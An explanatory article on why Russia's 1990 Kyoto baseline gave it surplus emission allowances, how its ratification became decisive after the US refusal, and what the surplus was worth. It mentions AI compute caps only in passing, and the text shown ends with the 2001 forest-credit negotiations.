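# Russia's ratification of the Kyoto Protocol: surplus emission allowances, WTO entry and the lesson for compute allowances

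## What did the Kyoto Protocol require, and why did it come to depend on Russia?

The Kyoto Protocol is an international climate treaty adopted in Kyoto, Japan, on 11 December 1997. It set numerical limits on industrialised countries' greenhouse gas emissions and let those countries trade the resulting allowances. The treaty took seven years to gain legal effect, and for the last part of that time, whether it would do so depended on Russia. Russia stood to receive more allowances than it needed because negotiators had based its limit on its emissions in 1990, just before its economy collapsed. It ratified the treaty in November 2004, six months after the European Union agreed terms for Russia's entry to the World Trade Organization (WTO).

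It is disputed whether Russia ratified because of the spare allowances. The answer also matters for proposals to cap the computing power used to train and run AI systems. Some of these proposals would give countries allowances in proportion to their past or existing use, and anyone who pursues such a cap will also have to persuade reluctant countries to join.

### Limits, allowances and trading

The Protocol grew out of the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) of 1992. Annex I of that convention lists the industrialised and former communist countries, known as Annex I countries. The developed countries among them accepted a non-binding aim of bringing their emissions back to 1990 levels by 2000. In Berlin in 1995, the convention's members judged this inadequate and opened talks on stronger commitments, according to the UN booklet *The Kyoto Protocol*. Their decision,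 the Berlin Mandate, ruled out new commitments for developing countries. American opponents of the Protocol later made that exclusion their main complaint.

The treaty text, printed in the UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties on Its Third Session* (1998), has a simple core. Each Annex I country has a percentage against its name: 92 for the European Union and its members, 93 for the United States, 94 for Japan and Canada, 100 for Russia and Ukraine, 108 for Australia. The percentage fixes how much the country may emit over the five years from 2008 to 2012, the first commitment period:

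*assigned amount = percentage × emissions in 1990 × 5*

A country that emitted 100 million tonnes in 1990 and has a limit of 92% of that level, for example, receives allowances for 92 million tonnes a year for five years, or 460 million in all. It may emit 100 million tonnes in one year and 84 million in the next, since only the five-year total counts. The total covers six greenhouse gases, each converted into the quantity of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect. Each tonne corresponds to one tradable allowance, called an assigned amount unit (AAU). Together the limits were meant to bring the group's emissions at least 5% below the 1990 level.

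Russia's 100% limit therefore allowed it to emit as much per year, on average over the period, as it had in 1990. Former communist countries could ask for a different base year, but 1990 favored Russia because its emissions had fallen far below that level by the time the negotiators met.

Under the Protocol, a limit above a country's actual emissions was valuable because the unused allowances did not lapse. Article 17 let countries with limits trade allowances, which were subtracted from the seller's assigned amount and added to the buyer's. Article 3.13 let a country add its unused allowances to its allowance for later periods, which is called banking. A third route was Joint Implementation, in which one country with a limit pays for an emission-cutting project in another and takes the resulting credits. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a reporting service that follows UN environmental talks,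 also listed a "clean development mechanism" for projects in developing countries.

The protocol required trading to be "supplemental to domestic actions", but the negotiators at Kyoto did not say how much trading that allowed, and they left the detailed trading rules to later conferences. Changing a country's limit required that country's written consent, so once Russia had its 100% limit, the other governments could not lower it on their own.

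### Signing, ratifying and entering into force

None of this bound any country in December 1997. A government first signs a treaty, which signals support and usually an intention to join. It then ratifies the treaty by completing the steps its constitution requires and depositing a formal document, in this case with the UN Secretary-General. The treaty enters into force when enough countries have ratified it, and its obligations then apply only to those countries.

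Some countries that signed the Protocol ratified it years later or not at all. According to the United Nations list of signatures and ratifications, the United States signed on 12 November 1998 and never ratified. Russia signed on 11 March 1999, four days before the Protocol closed for signature, and took more than five and a half years to ratify.

Article 25 defines "enough countries" through two conditions, and both had to hold:

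- At least 55 members of the 1992 convention had to ratify.
- The ratifying countries had to include Annex I countries that together produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990.

The Protocol would then enter into force on the ninetieth day after the ratification that completed the pair.

The condition on the number of countries was the easier one to meet. Iceland became the 55th to ratify on 23 May 2002. Of those 55, only Romania, the Czech Republic and Iceland were Annex I countries whose emissions were counted, and together they accounted for about 2.5% of the 1990 total. The other 52 had no emission limits to meet. If the number of countries had been the only condition, the treaty could have come into force covering almost none of the emissions it was meant to limit.

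The negotiators attached a table of 1990 emissions to the treaty report for use in applying the second condition. It covers only carbon dioxide, excludes forestry and land use, and includes the 34 Annex I countries that had submitted their first national reports by the day of adoption. The United States had 36.1% of the total, Russia 17.4%, Japan 8.5% and Germany 7.4%. Ukraine had not submitted a report and is not in the table, so its ratification in April 2004 did not change the percentage.

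These weights stayed fixed, so Russia's share for the purposes of Article 25 was still 17.4% in 1999, although its emissions had dropped by more than a third. The choice of 1990 thus helped Russia through both its allowances and its weight in the ratification count.

At first, neither Russia nor any other single country could veto the Protocol, because blocking it required countries with more than 45% of the emissions to stay out. If every other Annex I country ratified, the total would reach 100 − 17.4 = 82.6% without Russia, or 100 − 36.1 = 63.9% without the United States, both above the 55% threshold.

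### The American refusal

On 25 July 1997, before the Protocol existed, the Senate adopted a resolution on climate agreements. The U.S. Senate's *S. Res. 98* (1997) stated that the United States should not sign any agreement that set new limits for Annex I countries unless it also set scheduled commitments for developing countries in the same period, or any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy. The vote, recorded in the U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 105th Congress* (1997), was 95 to 0, with five senators not voting. The resolution was advisory, but ratification needs the consent of two thirds of the Senate, and the Berlin Mandate had already ruled out the developing-country commitments the senators wanted. President Bill Clinton's administration signed the Protocol anyway but never submitted it to the Senate.

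Talks on the detailed rules then broke down in The Hague in November 2000. An AFP report in the Mail & Guardian blamed a conflict between the European Union and the United States over market mechanisms that would make the targets cheaper to meet. George W. Bush took office two months later. On 13 March 2001 he wrote to four Republican senators that he opposed the Protocol because it exempted 80% of the world, including China and India, and would seriously harm the US economy (White House, *Text of a Letter from the President to Senators Hagel, Helms, Craig*, 2001). Later that month Christine Todd Whitman, the head of the Environmental Protection Agency, said, "We have no interest in implementing that treaty," according to The Christian Science Monitor's *The costs of bowing out of global-warming treaty*.

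People usually call this the American withdrawal, but the United States was never a party to the Protocol. In the White House's *Press Briefing by Ari Fleischer* (2001) of 28 March, Bush's spokesman said that the United States had signed but not ratified the treaty, and that it was not in effect. He also told reporters that the Senate had voted 95 to 0 against ratification, but that vote was on a resolution, nearly five months before the Protocol was adopted. He said that only one country, Romania, had ratified, and took this as a sign that other governments shared the president's view. By the UN list, 33 countries had ratified by then, but Romania was the only one with an emission limit, so he was closer to the truth on the measure that mattered for the 55%.

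Any hope that Washington's climate policy review would bring the United States back to the Protocol faded in the summer. On 11 June, Bush described the Protocol as "fatally flawed in fundamental ways" (Bush 2001, *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*).

### How Russia became pivotal

Without the United States, the remaining Annex I countries could reach at most 63.9%. Without Russia's 17.4% as well, they could reach only 46.5%, which was 8.5 points short of the required 55%. The agreement therefore could not take effect unless Russia ratified it.

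After the United States refused to ratify, Russia was the only other country with a large enough share of emissions to block the Protocol alone, though Japan came close. The remaining countries' combined share exceeded the 55% threshold by 8.9 points, and Japan's share was 8.5%. If all of them except Japan had ratified, the Protocol would still have met the threshold, with about 55.3%. But Australia, with 2.1%, did not ratify until December 2007. Its absence cut the margin to 6.8 points, so Japan or Germany could also have blocked the treaty. Both gave up that power by ratifying in the spring of 2002, and by the middle of that year Russia was the only large emitter, apart from the United States, that still had it.

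By the end of 2002 the count of Annex I countries, combining the UN's list of dates with the 1990 emissions table, stood like this:

| Ratified by the end of 2002 | Date | Share of Annex I carbon dioxide in 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| The European Union's 15 members at the time | 31 May 2002 | 24.2% |
| Japan | 4 June 2002 | 8.5% |
| Poland | 13 December 2002 | 3.0% |
| Canada | 17 December 2002 | 3.3% |
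| Ten smaller emitters, among them Romania, the Czech Republic and Norway | March 2001 to December 2002 | 4.9% |
| Total (rows rounded) | | 44.1% |

Apart from Russia and the United States, only Australia, Switzerland, Liechtenstein and Monaco had yet to ratify, and together they accounted for 2.4% of the emissions counted. Switzerland's ratification in July 2003 raised the total to 44.4%, but the treaty could not take effect without Russia or the United States.

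They could not change the threshold either. Only a meeting of the Protocol's parties could adopt amendments, and the first such meeting would come after the Protocol entered into force. The alternatives to winning over Russia were persuading the United States to ratify or negotiating a new treaty.

Russia's government understood its position. The declaration it attached to its ratification lists, among the factors it had weighed, that "the Protocol can enter into force only if the Russian Federation ratifies it". This was true only as long as the United States did not ratify, because American ratification would have carried the total past 80% without Russia. Moscow had little reason to expect that from the Bush administration. The American refusal also hurt Russia, because it removed the largest likely buyer of Russia's spare allowances.

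At first few people expected a long wait. Douma and Ratsiborinskaya, in *The Russian Federation and the Kyoto Protocol*, note that Russia and the European Community announced in October 2001 that they would work together towards early ratification. Three years of promises and delays followed. The main dates, from the UN list and, for the steps in Moscow, from Douma and Ratsiborinskaya, are these:

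- **11 December 1997:** Governments adopt the Protocol in Kyoto.
- **12 November 1998:** The United States signs.
- **11 March 1999:** Russia signs.
- **March 2001:** The Bush administration rejects the Protocol.
- **23 May 2002:** Iceland becomes the 55th country to ratify, which meets the first condition of Article 25.
- **31 May and 4 June 2002:** The European Union and its members ratify, followed by Japan.
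- **September 2002:** Russia's prime minister, Mikhail Kasyanov, tells the World Summit on Sustainable Development in Johannesburg that ratification will come "in the very near future".
- **29 September 2003:** President Vladimir Putin opens a climate conference in Moscow without giving a date for ratification.
- **21 May 2004:** At a summit with the European Union, Putin promises to speed up ratification and mentions EU concessions in the WTO talks.
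- **22 October 2004:** The State Duma, the lower house of Russia's parliament, approves ratification by 334 votes to 73.
- **18 November 2004:** Russia deposits its ratification with the United Nations, which lifts the total to about 62%.
- **16 February 2005:** The Protocol enters into force, on the ninetieth day.

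## How did a 1990 baseline give Russia more allowances than it needed?

Russia's emissions limit for 2008 to 2012 was based on its 1990 emissions, but much of its Soviet-era industry collapsed in between. A country's surplus allowances are the difference between the allowances it receives and what it would emit without any climate policy. Negotiators set Russia's allowances at Kyoto in December 1997, but its emissions would depend on how fast its shrunken economy recovered, which experts were still debating in 2004.

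### The fall in emissions

Carbon dioxide emissions in the Soviet Union peaked in the late 1980s and dropped sharply in the early 1990s, after central planning broke down. Russia's emissions therefore fell below their 1990 level well before anyone signed the Protocol. Batruch (1998), in *"Hot Air" as Precedent for Developing Countries?*, writes that negotiators at Kyoto knew Russian and Ukrainian emissions were almost 30% below 1990. A country that emits 70 units under a limit of 100 can raise its emissions by more than 40% before reaching the limit.

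The gap had grown wider by the time Russia signed. According to the Russian inventories that Douma and Ratsiborinskaya cite, emissions were 38% below the 1990 level in 1999. They then began to rise, but were still 30% below it in 2004, the year of ratification. These figures are approximate. *Russia and the Kyoto Protocol* (Henry and Sundstrom, 2007) estimates the fall between 1990 and 2000 at 30%, and Russia's early reports to the UN did not follow the prescribed formats.

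A later base year would have removed much of the surplus, but there were few serious alternatives to 1990. The 1992 convention already used it, and so did most proposals for the new treaty. *Tracing the Origins of the Kyoto Protocol* (Depledge 2000), a history of the drafting written for the UN, describes two alternatives. One was an average over several years, such as 1988 to 1992, which failed partly because data from before 1990 were incomplete. The other was 1995, which Japan tried to revive late in the talks. Raúl Estrada-Oyuela, the Argentine diplomat who chaired the negotiations, did not want to reopen one of the few questions on which countries broadly agreed.

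### How large was the surplus?

The most detailed early estimate comes from *The Kyoto Protocol Emission Allocations* (Victor, Nakicenovic and Victor, 2001). It uses six scenarios of future energy use developed by the World Energy Council and the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, a research institute near Vienna. The scenarios differ in how fast economies grow and which fuels they burn. Each gives fossil-fuel carbon dioxide emissions for the whole former Soviet Union at ten-year intervals. Victor and colleagues interpolated to estimate emissions for 2008 to 2012, assigned Russia 63% of them based on its 1990 share, and compared the result with the Kyoto limit.

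For the "middle course" scenario, the subtraction looks like this, in millions of tonnes of carbon:

*allowances: 650 a year in 1990 × 100% × 5 years = 3,250*

*projected emissions, 2008 to 2012: 2,373*

*surplus: 3,250 − 2,373 = 877*

Each Kyoto allowance covers one tonne of carbon dioxide, which weighs 44/12 times as much as the carbon in it. The surplus of 877 million tonnes of carbon is therefore about 3.2 billion allowances. The other scenarios give smaller figures. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the third.

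| Scenario | Main assumptions | Russian surplus, 2008–2012 (million tonnes of carbon) | In million tonnes of carbon dioxide | Average emissions compared with 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | High growth, mostly coal | 9 | 33 | 0.3% below |
| A1 | High growth, plentiful oil and gas | 102 | 374 | 3% below |
| A3 | High growth, cheaper renewables and nuclear power | 367 | 1,346 | 11% below |
| C1 | Strong environmental policy, nuclear power fades out | 532 | 1,951 | 16% below |
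| C2 | Strong environmental policy, new reactors | 552 | 2,024 | 17% below |
| B | "Middle course", weak recovery | 877 | 3,216 | 27% below |

The middle scenario, B, gives the largest surplus because it has the weakest recovery in the former Soviet Union, and a weak economy burns less fuel. The two "green" scenarios, C1 and C2, give smaller surpluses. They also include a rising carbon tax, so they do not strictly measure a surplus that would exist without climate policy. Expert reviewers of the scenarios thought B was the most likely outcome.

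The evidence available by 2007 also favored scenario B. Russia's emissions in 2004 were 30% below the 1990 level, and the government forecast that carbon dioxide emissions would still be about 25% below it at the end of 2012, according to Douma and Ratsiborinskaya. If emissions averaged 25% to 30% below the 1990 level over the five years, the surplus would be roughly 810 to 975 million tonnes of carbon, a range that includes the estimate of 877 million. Scenarios A1 and A2, in which Russia nearly used up its allowances, look very inaccurate.

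Andrei Illarionov, President Putin's economic adviser, argued that Russia would have no surplus. He said output would double within a decade and push emissions past the 1990 level, so Russia would have to buy allowances. His institute calculated in 2004 that staying under the limit until 2012 would hold growth to 1.25% a year. Economists at the American group Environmental Defense replied that even if output doubled by 2012, emissions would reach only 86% of the permitted level, as Henry and Sundstrom recount.

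The dispute was about how closely emissions follow output. Illarionov claimed that each 1% of economic growth brought 2% more carbon dioxide. But Russia's economy grew by 30% between 1998 and 2003, while its carbon dioxide emissions rose by only 11% between 1999 and 2004. Several years of fast growth had closed so little of the gap between Russia's emissions and their 1990 level because the country was using energy more efficiently.

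The middle scenario implies a surplus of about 275 million tonnes of carbon a year for the whole former Soviet Union, which is close to other estimates. The US Energy Information Administration projected 324 million for 2010, and an American modeling group projected 247 million, according to Victor and colleagues. The agency had raised its figure because the recession was longer and deeper than it had expected, and because the recovering economies burned more gas and less coal.

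All these estimates count only carbon dioxide from fossil fuels, which made up 79% of the greenhouse gas emissions that Russia reported for 1990. Methane made up most of the rest. If the other gases had fallen in proportion, the middle estimate would rise to about 4 billion allowances. By contrast, Reilly and colleagues estimated that counting the other gases could shrink the former Soviet surplus by nearly 60%. Victor and colleagues doubted this because the study had used American rather than Soviet data on the cost of cutting methane.

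The carbon balance of Russia's forests was even harder to estimate. Published figures for the early 1990s ranged from a net uptake of 184 million tonnes of carbon a year to a net release of 69 million. Over five years, that range is wider than the whole surplus in any of the six scenarios. The Protocol reduced the effect of this uncertainty by counting only some changes in forest cover in the first commitment period, but the rules were still in dispute when Victor and colleagues wrote.

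### What Russia asked for and what it got

Russia's opening position was close to the final result. In February 1997 it proposed that one group of countries, probably meaning the former communist ones, should only have to hold emissions at 1990 levels by 2010, while the others accepted further cuts. It later asked that economies in transition, the treaty's term for the former communist countries, be allowed to stay at 1990 levels until their income per person caught up with the rest of the industrialised world, which would have postponed any cut for decades.

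Some other governments' proposals would have suited Russia just as well. Zaire suggested no emission limits for the transition economies. The United States proposed that every industrialised country return to its 1990 level, which for Russia meant the same 100%. But the European Union proposed a uniform cut of 15%, and the small island states proposed one of 20%.

In the middle scenario, Russia would still have had a surplus of about 390 million tonnes of carbon after a 15% cut, and about 230 million after a 20% cut. Removing the surplus would have required a limit of 73% of 1990 emissions, and Depledge records no country asking for a limit close to that for Russia in the first commitment period.

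At a negotiating session in July and August 1997, the European Union warned that rich countries could meet their limits without any further cuts by buying up reductions that had already happened, notably in the transition economies. This was the first time anyone in the talks had raised the problem that became known as "hot air". A draft clause would have barred countries from trading on the basis of emission levels reached before the trading system began. Estrada kept the clause in his October draft. Negotiators later bracketed it as disputed text, and he left it out of the version he circulated on the evening of 9 December, two days before adoption.

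By then, developing countries wanted to delete the article on trading, and at about 3:30 a.m. in the final session Estrada told delegates that the issue "could blow up the whole protocol". He kept trading in the protocol by permitting it in principle and leaving the rules to later conferences. Russia therefore left Kyoto with its surplus and no agreed restriction specifically on selling it.

The limits were also set in a hurry. On 8 December Estrada gave countries until three the next afternoon to send him their numbers. None officially did, so he wrote his own list from earlier pledges and what he had heard of the latest positions. It listed cuts of 8% for the European Union, 5% for the United States, 4.5% for Japan, and 5% for Russia and Ukraine.

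Delegations then went to see Estrada about their numbers. In the last plenary, he invited the industrialised countries to bring their final figures to the podium, where the secretariat copied them into a blank table. Most kept the figures he had given them. Nine changed theirs, five of them to a weaker limit. Russia and Ukraine were among those five, and both went from a 5% cut to no cut. Estrada had hoped to announce a collective reduction of 6%, and Depledge says he couldn't because of these two changes. The conference adopted the table with almost no discussion.

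That last-minute concession raised Russia's annual allowance by five percent of its 1990 emissions. Over five years, this comes to about 163 million tonnes of carbon, less than a fifth of the surplus in the middle scenario. The rest of the surplus came from the choice of base year and was already in Estrada's draft.

### An inducement, a concession or an accident?

Batruch, a legal scholar writing a year after Kyoto, describes the surplus as a concession to countries already in hardship, which the negotiators did not want to constrain. In her account, they generally expected the slump to be temporary and emissions to recover at least partly before 2008, though nobody knew how far. The 1992 convention had already allowed the transition economies "a certain degree of flexibility". Michael Grubb, a British climate policy researcher who attended the talks, called the extra allowances a "safety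 margin". Batruch relied partly on conversations with him and with a Ukrainian deputy environment minister, and she presents the negotiators' motive as apparent rather than documented.

She also raises the possibility that Russia and Ukraine received the surplus in exchange for accepting limits at once, while developing countries accepted none. This is partly right, because once the negotiators gave up looking for a formula, each country in effect took the limit it could agree to, and an easy limit helped secure Russia's consent. But the same was true of every other country on the list. Depledge's history, which Estrada reviewed, contains no sign that anyone offered Russia spare allowances in return for ratifying. There was also no pressing reason to do so, since Russia alone could not block the treaty in 1997.

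The surplus most likely began as a side effect of a base year that nearly everyone wanted for other reasons. Governments knew about it and let it stand. Russia defended the baseline knowingly. Henry and Sundstrom say that Russia and Ukraine insisted on the 1990 level even though their emissions had dropped substantially. The European Union had competing worries. India Environment Portal's *High anxiety*, a report from the conference, describes how the EU wanted its main economic rivals, the United States and Japan, to face commitments comparable to its own.

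### Other countries' easy terms

Other countries also gained from their baselines. In 1996 the members of the climate convention had allowed Bulgaria, Hungary, Poland and Romania to measure their emissions against years before their economies collapsed, when emissions were 15% to 17% higher than in 1990. The Protocol kept those base years. Romania's limit, for example, was 92% of its base-year emissions, which were 16% above the 1990 level, so it could emit about 7% more than in 1990. Victor and colleagues calculate that the earlier base years changed Eastern Europe's combined limit from 7% below 1990 emissions to 3.3% above.

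The United States had argued against any special base years, while Poland and the European Union supported them. Russia kept 1990, although an earlier year might have given it slightly more allowances, since Soviet emissions had peaked in the late 1980s. Russia tried instead to widen the "flexibility" clause to cover the emission limits themselves, but Estrada refused to reopen the text.

Australia and Iceland got a different concession, limits above their 1990 emissions. Australia had never formally proposed a number, but the other delegations understood that it wanted an increase. Estrada's list gave it a 5% increase, and it took 8%. In the final meeting it also secured a sentence that let some countries add emissions from land-use change, such as clearing forest, to their 1990 baseline. Iceland received a 10% increase because its economy was small and its emissions were already low, but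 it still complained that it could not meet the target. These increases made room for growth that the two countries expected, whereas Russia's limit was already far above its actual emissions when the conference adopted it.

The negotiators understood that the choice of base year could change how many allowances a country received. When the United States proposed 1995 as the base year for three industrial gases, mainly to help Japan, Norway objected that it had cut its emissions of those gases since 1990 and would lose credit for the cuts. The compromise let each country choose between the two years. The negotiators also rejected Czech and Polish requests to save up reductions made before the first commitment period. If they had agreed and applied the rule to every transition economy, Russia could have added to its surplus the reductions from years when its emissions were far below the 1990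 level.

### "Hot air" or compensation?

Critics called the surplus "hot air" because it did not come from any effort to cut emissions. Suppose Russia has a limit of 100 units and would emit 70 whatever happened. If it sells the other 30 to Japan, Japan can emit 30 units above its own limit. Both countries comply, but the atmosphere receives 30 units more than it would have without the sale. Victor and colleagues avoided the phrase, which they attributed to politically hostile observers. They had called the surplus a "bubble" in an earlier version of their paper, *The Kyoto Protocol Carbon Bubble* (Victor, Nakicenovic and Victor, 1998), and had settled on "carbon surplus" by 2001.

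Douma and Ratsiborinskaya write that the surplus came out of a "humiliating economic decline" and that Russians probably regarded the proceeds of selling it as compensation, not as a windfall. Batruch writes that the transition economies in general did not think they had received a windfall, since they considered it natural to have the same base year as everyone else and predicted that their economies would recover. Her Ukrainian source argued that Ukraine bore limited responsibility for its past emissions because a foreign authority had dictated them, an argument Russia could hardly make.

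The economy really did collapse, and emissions fell with it. But that doesn't answer the critics' objection that selling the surplus allowances adds to emissions, whether or not the seller deserves the money. The surplus was also a poor form of compensation, because it depended on how much a country's emissions had fallen rather than how much its people had lost.

Batruch asked why, if economic hardship justified spare allowances for Russia, it did not also justify them for developing countries, whose hardship was not temporary. In 1988 the transition economies emitted 4.25 tonnes of carbon per person and the developing countries 0.87. A rule that bases allowances on past emissions gives more to those who have already emitted more, and Batruch thought that developing countries would do better to ask for equal allowances per person.

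## What were the surplus allowances worth to Russia?

In the middle scenario Russia would have about 3.2 billion allowances to spare, but the Protocol set no price for them. Their value depended on what other countries would pay and on how Russia sold them, because selling the whole surplus at once would drive the price down. Economists writing before 2001 thought the surplus could bring in tens of billions of dollars. By 2004 one estimate put Russia's income at no more than $2 billion a year, largely because the United States, the biggest expected buyer, had rejected the treaty.

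### Estimates with the United States as a buyer

Victor and colleagues, who finished their paper before the American refusal, valued the surplus in each of their scenarios at 20, 50 and 150 dollars per tonne of carbon. A tonne of carbon corresponds to about 3.7 allowances, which makes these prices roughly 5, 14 and 41 dollars per allowance. The lowest price is within the range that the US Council of Economic Advisers had published. Critics thought the council had assumed unrealistically cheap emission cuts and smoothly working markets. The two higher prices are typical of other economic models, 50 dollars under optimistic assumptions and 150 under pessimistic ones.

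For the middle scenario, the multiplication gives these results, in billions of 1990 dollars:

| Price per tonne of carbon | Russia, 2008–2012 | Ukraine, 2008–2012 | Both countries, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 18 | 5 | 4 |
| $50 | 44 | 12 | 11 |
| $150 | 132 | 36 | 34 |

Henry and Sundstrom attribute almost the same range, 4 to 35 billion dollars a year, to Russia alone, but that range includes Ukraine's income. Russia's share would be about 3.5 to 26 billion a year. For comparison, Russia earned about 10 billion dollars from natural gas exports in 1997.

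The surplus would be both large and valuable only if the former Soviet economies stayed weak while the West grew and kept burning fossil fuels, as in the middle scenario. If Russia's economy grew quickly by burning coal, allowances might cost more than 150 dollars per tonne of carbon, but Russia would have so few to spare that they would bring in only about a billion dollars over the five years. In the two "green" scenarios, Russia would have plenty to spare, but the other countries could meet their limits without buying them, so the price would be close to zero.

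Victor and colleagues also noted that, even then, projects in developing countries might supply so many cheap credits that allowances would sell for very little, and the five-year windfall would shrink to ten billion dollars or less.

### The largest buyer leaves

*The Kyoto-Marrakech System*, an Imperial College study by Grubb, compares countries' emissions in 2000 with their Kyoto limits. The United States was about 300 million tonnes of carbon a year over its limit, the European Union about 70 million, Canada about 40 million and Japan a little under 30 million. Russia was 196 million tonnes under its limit and Ukraine 87 million.

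With the United States in the treaty, the main buyers were short of about 440 million tonnes a year, far more than Russia and Ukraine could supply. Without the United States, they were short of about 140 million, half of what Russia and Ukraine had to spare. The Eastern European countries about to join the EU had roughly another 80 million to spare. Spare allowances cost nothing to produce, so if sellers have more than buyers need and compete freely, they will undercut each other until the price is almost zero.

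Economic models showed the same thing. In four studies that Grubb compares, the American exit cuts the projected price by 55% to 84%, from a range of $15–52 per allowance to $5–14. A fifth study puts the new price close to zero. According to Grubb, projected prices also fell because forecasters had lowered their emissions forecasts, especially for Russia and Ukraine, and because governments had agreed to credit countries for carbon absorbed by their forests. But he considers the loss of the United States an extremely big factor on its own.

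The surplus may even have helped to drive away the United States, Russia's best potential customer. Bernard, Paltsev and colleagues (2003), in *Russia's Role in the Kyoto Protocol*, argue that the United States rejected the treaty partly because its cheapest way to comply was to buy large quantities of allowances from Russia. This is plausible, but Bush gave other reasons in his letter to the senators.

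In 2004 the consultancy Cambridge Economic Policy Associates estimated that Russia would earn between 150 million and 2 billion dollars a year from emissions trading, as Henry and Sundstrom report. Even the top of that range is well below the 3.5 billion dollars a year Russia would have earned at Victor and colleagues' lowest price.

### Selling less to earn more

Russia could raise the price of allowances by holding some back. Suppose buyers would take 100 allowances at a price of zero, and one fewer for each dollar added to the price. A seller with 100 allowances would earn nothing by selling them all, but could sell 50 at $50 each, earning $2,500 and keeping the other 50. Holding back increases revenue as long as selling 1% less raises the price by more than 1%.

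Bernard and colleagues calculated how much such a strategy could earn, taking the demand for allowances and the cost of cutting emissions from two models of the world economy. They treated Russia and Ukraine as a single seller, assumed that all the Kyoto limits would stay in place until 2040, and counted only carbon dioxide from fossil fuels. They used a discount rate of 5% a year, so a dollar next year counts for about 5% less than a dollar now.

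They then compared three ways of selling. Russia and Ukraine could sell freely at the market price, or withhold allowances to get the most out of each period separately, or plan sales over the whole time and bank some allowances for later. One of the two models, GEMINI-E3, gives the following gains for Russia up to 2040, compared with a Kyoto Protocol without any trading:

| Strategy | Gain with the United States in (billion dollars) | Gain with the United States out (billion dollars) |
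|---|---|---|
| Sell freely | 389 | 147 |
| Withhold, one period at a time | 406 | 239 |
| Withhold and bank over the whole time | 411 | 267 |

If Russia sells its surplus allowances freely, the American exit from the treaty costs it 242 billion dollars. The best selling strategy recovers about half of that. This strategy adds 82% to Russia's gain with the United States out of the treaty, compared with only 6% if the United States takes part.

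The comparison between the columns is more reliable than the sums. The sums include income from allowances and effects on the rest of Russia's trade, and they run for decades beyond 2012, when the only limits governments had agreed on would end. They also depend on Russia and Ukraine acting as one, which Bernard and colleagues admit may be unrealistic.

Studies from after the American exit generally found that Russia and Ukraine would do best to sell about half of their surplus, at 5 to 16 dollars per allowance, and hold back the rest. Grubb reports a simulation by Criqui and Kitous in which the former communist countries together earn most by selling only 20% of their surplus, at 5 to 7 dollars per allowance. They would then share a little over 2 billion dollars a year.

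### Ukraine and other rivals

A country that withholds allowances raises the price for every other seller too. If Russia withheld its allowances and Ukraine did not, Ukraine could sell its whole surplus at the higher price, and that surplus alone would cover more than half of what the remaining buyers needed. Grubb compares Russia to Saudi Arabia, which can support the oil price by producing less but may lose the revenue to its rivals.

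He thought the two countries might gain enough from restraint to cooperate, despite their quarrels over gas supplies and payments. Bringing in the Eastern Europeans looked much harder, because they were about to join the European Union and Russia feared that the EU would buy from them first and need little from anyone else.

Credits from projects in developing countries would also compete with Russia's allowances, though nobody knew how many there would be. Bernard and colleagues tried supplies ranging from zero to generous, assuming that Russia and Ukraine planned their sales together over the whole period. More credits made little difference to the price in the early years but lowered it in the long run, when the two countries would be selling the allowances they had banked.

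### Keeping allowances for later

Russia could bank the allowances it did not sell. Banking pays if the price rises faster than the discount rate. At a discount rate of 5% a year, an allowance worth 5 dollars in 2010 would have to sell for more than 8 dollars in 2020. Stricter limits after 2012 or an American return to the treaty might have raised the price that far. In *The cost of meeting the Kyoto Protocol*, Persson and Azar (2003) proposed that governments deal with the surplus by agreeing early on tighter limits for later periods. In their model, this led countries to bank allowances and cut emissions sooner.

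Victor and colleagues doubted that Russia would wait to sell its surplus. Governments were going to renegotiate the limits for each new period, and a country with many unused allowances could expect the others to take the surplus away by setting it a tighter limit. They concluded that Russia and Ukraine had a strong incentive to sell while they could. The risk was real. By the time governments were negotiating the next agreement, *The Dead Souls* (Korppoo and Spencer, 2009) was calling the transfer of Russia's surplus into the new period an "extreme threat" to that agreement.

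Caution was another reason to hold some allowances back. Russian forecasters disagreed about when the country's emissions would pass their 1990 level. *On Costs and Benefits of Russia's Participation in the Kyoto Protocol* (Digas, Maksimov and Schrattenholzer, 2009) compares forecasts that range from around 2010 to after 2020. The earliest date, from Illarionov's institute, looked implausible even then, but a government that took it seriously would not want to sell everything and then have to buy allowances back.

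### The effect on oil and gas exports

Russia earned much more from oil and gas than it could expect to earn from allowances, and the Protocol threatened some of that income. Countries that have to pay for their emissions burn less fuel, so Russia would export less oil and gas, at lower prices. Henry and Sundstrom cite Holtsmark's projection that a high allowance price would probably reduce Russia's oil and gas revenue.

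Withholding allowances further reduces Russia's earnings from fuel exports. If Japan cannot buy enough allowances from Russia, it has to cut its own fuel use by more. Russia therefore had to weigh a better price for its allowances against lower earnings from its main exports. The American exit made this trade-off less severe, because the Protocol would no longer reduce fuel use in the United States. Bernard and colleagues give this as one reason why withholding is so much more profitable without the Americans.

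Russia could avoid these losses by not ratifying, since the treaty could not take effect without it. In Bernard and colleagues' results, a Protocol without trading leaves Russia worse off than no Protocol, but income from allowances more than makes up for the damage. By these estimates, the effect on exports reduced Russia's gain from ratifying but did not eliminate it.

Who would get the money also mattered. Bernard and colleagues write that Russia's powerful energy lobby wanted foreign investment in its own industry and had little interest in payments to the government for spare allowances. Viktor Danilov-Danilian, a former head of Russia's environment agency, wrote that the money from allowances and Joint Implementation was "of no interest to the authorities". He may have overstated their indifference, because Russian negotiators had fought hard for more allowances in 2001.

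### More forest credits at Marrakesh

In July 2001, four months after the American refusal, the remaining governments met in Bonn and agreed on how much credit each country could claim for carbon absorbed by its managed forests. Each tonne of credit allowed a country to emit one more tonne. Grubb calls this essentially a windfall, since most industrialised countries already managed many of their forests. Russia's ceiling was about 17 million tonnes of carbon a year, according to edie's *Russia stalls final outcome of international climate talks*.

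Russia soon asked for more in a submission that the secretariat circulated in October as UNFCCC's *Views from a Party* (2001). At the Marrakesh conference, which began at the end of the month, it threatened to block the treaty's whole rulebook, edie reported. On 9 November the conference president proposed a ceiling of 25 million tonnes a year in UNFCCC's *Forest management activities under Article 3.4 of the Kyoto Protocol* (2001). UNFCCC's *Décision 12/CP.7* (2001), which governments adopted the next day, gave Russia 33 million.

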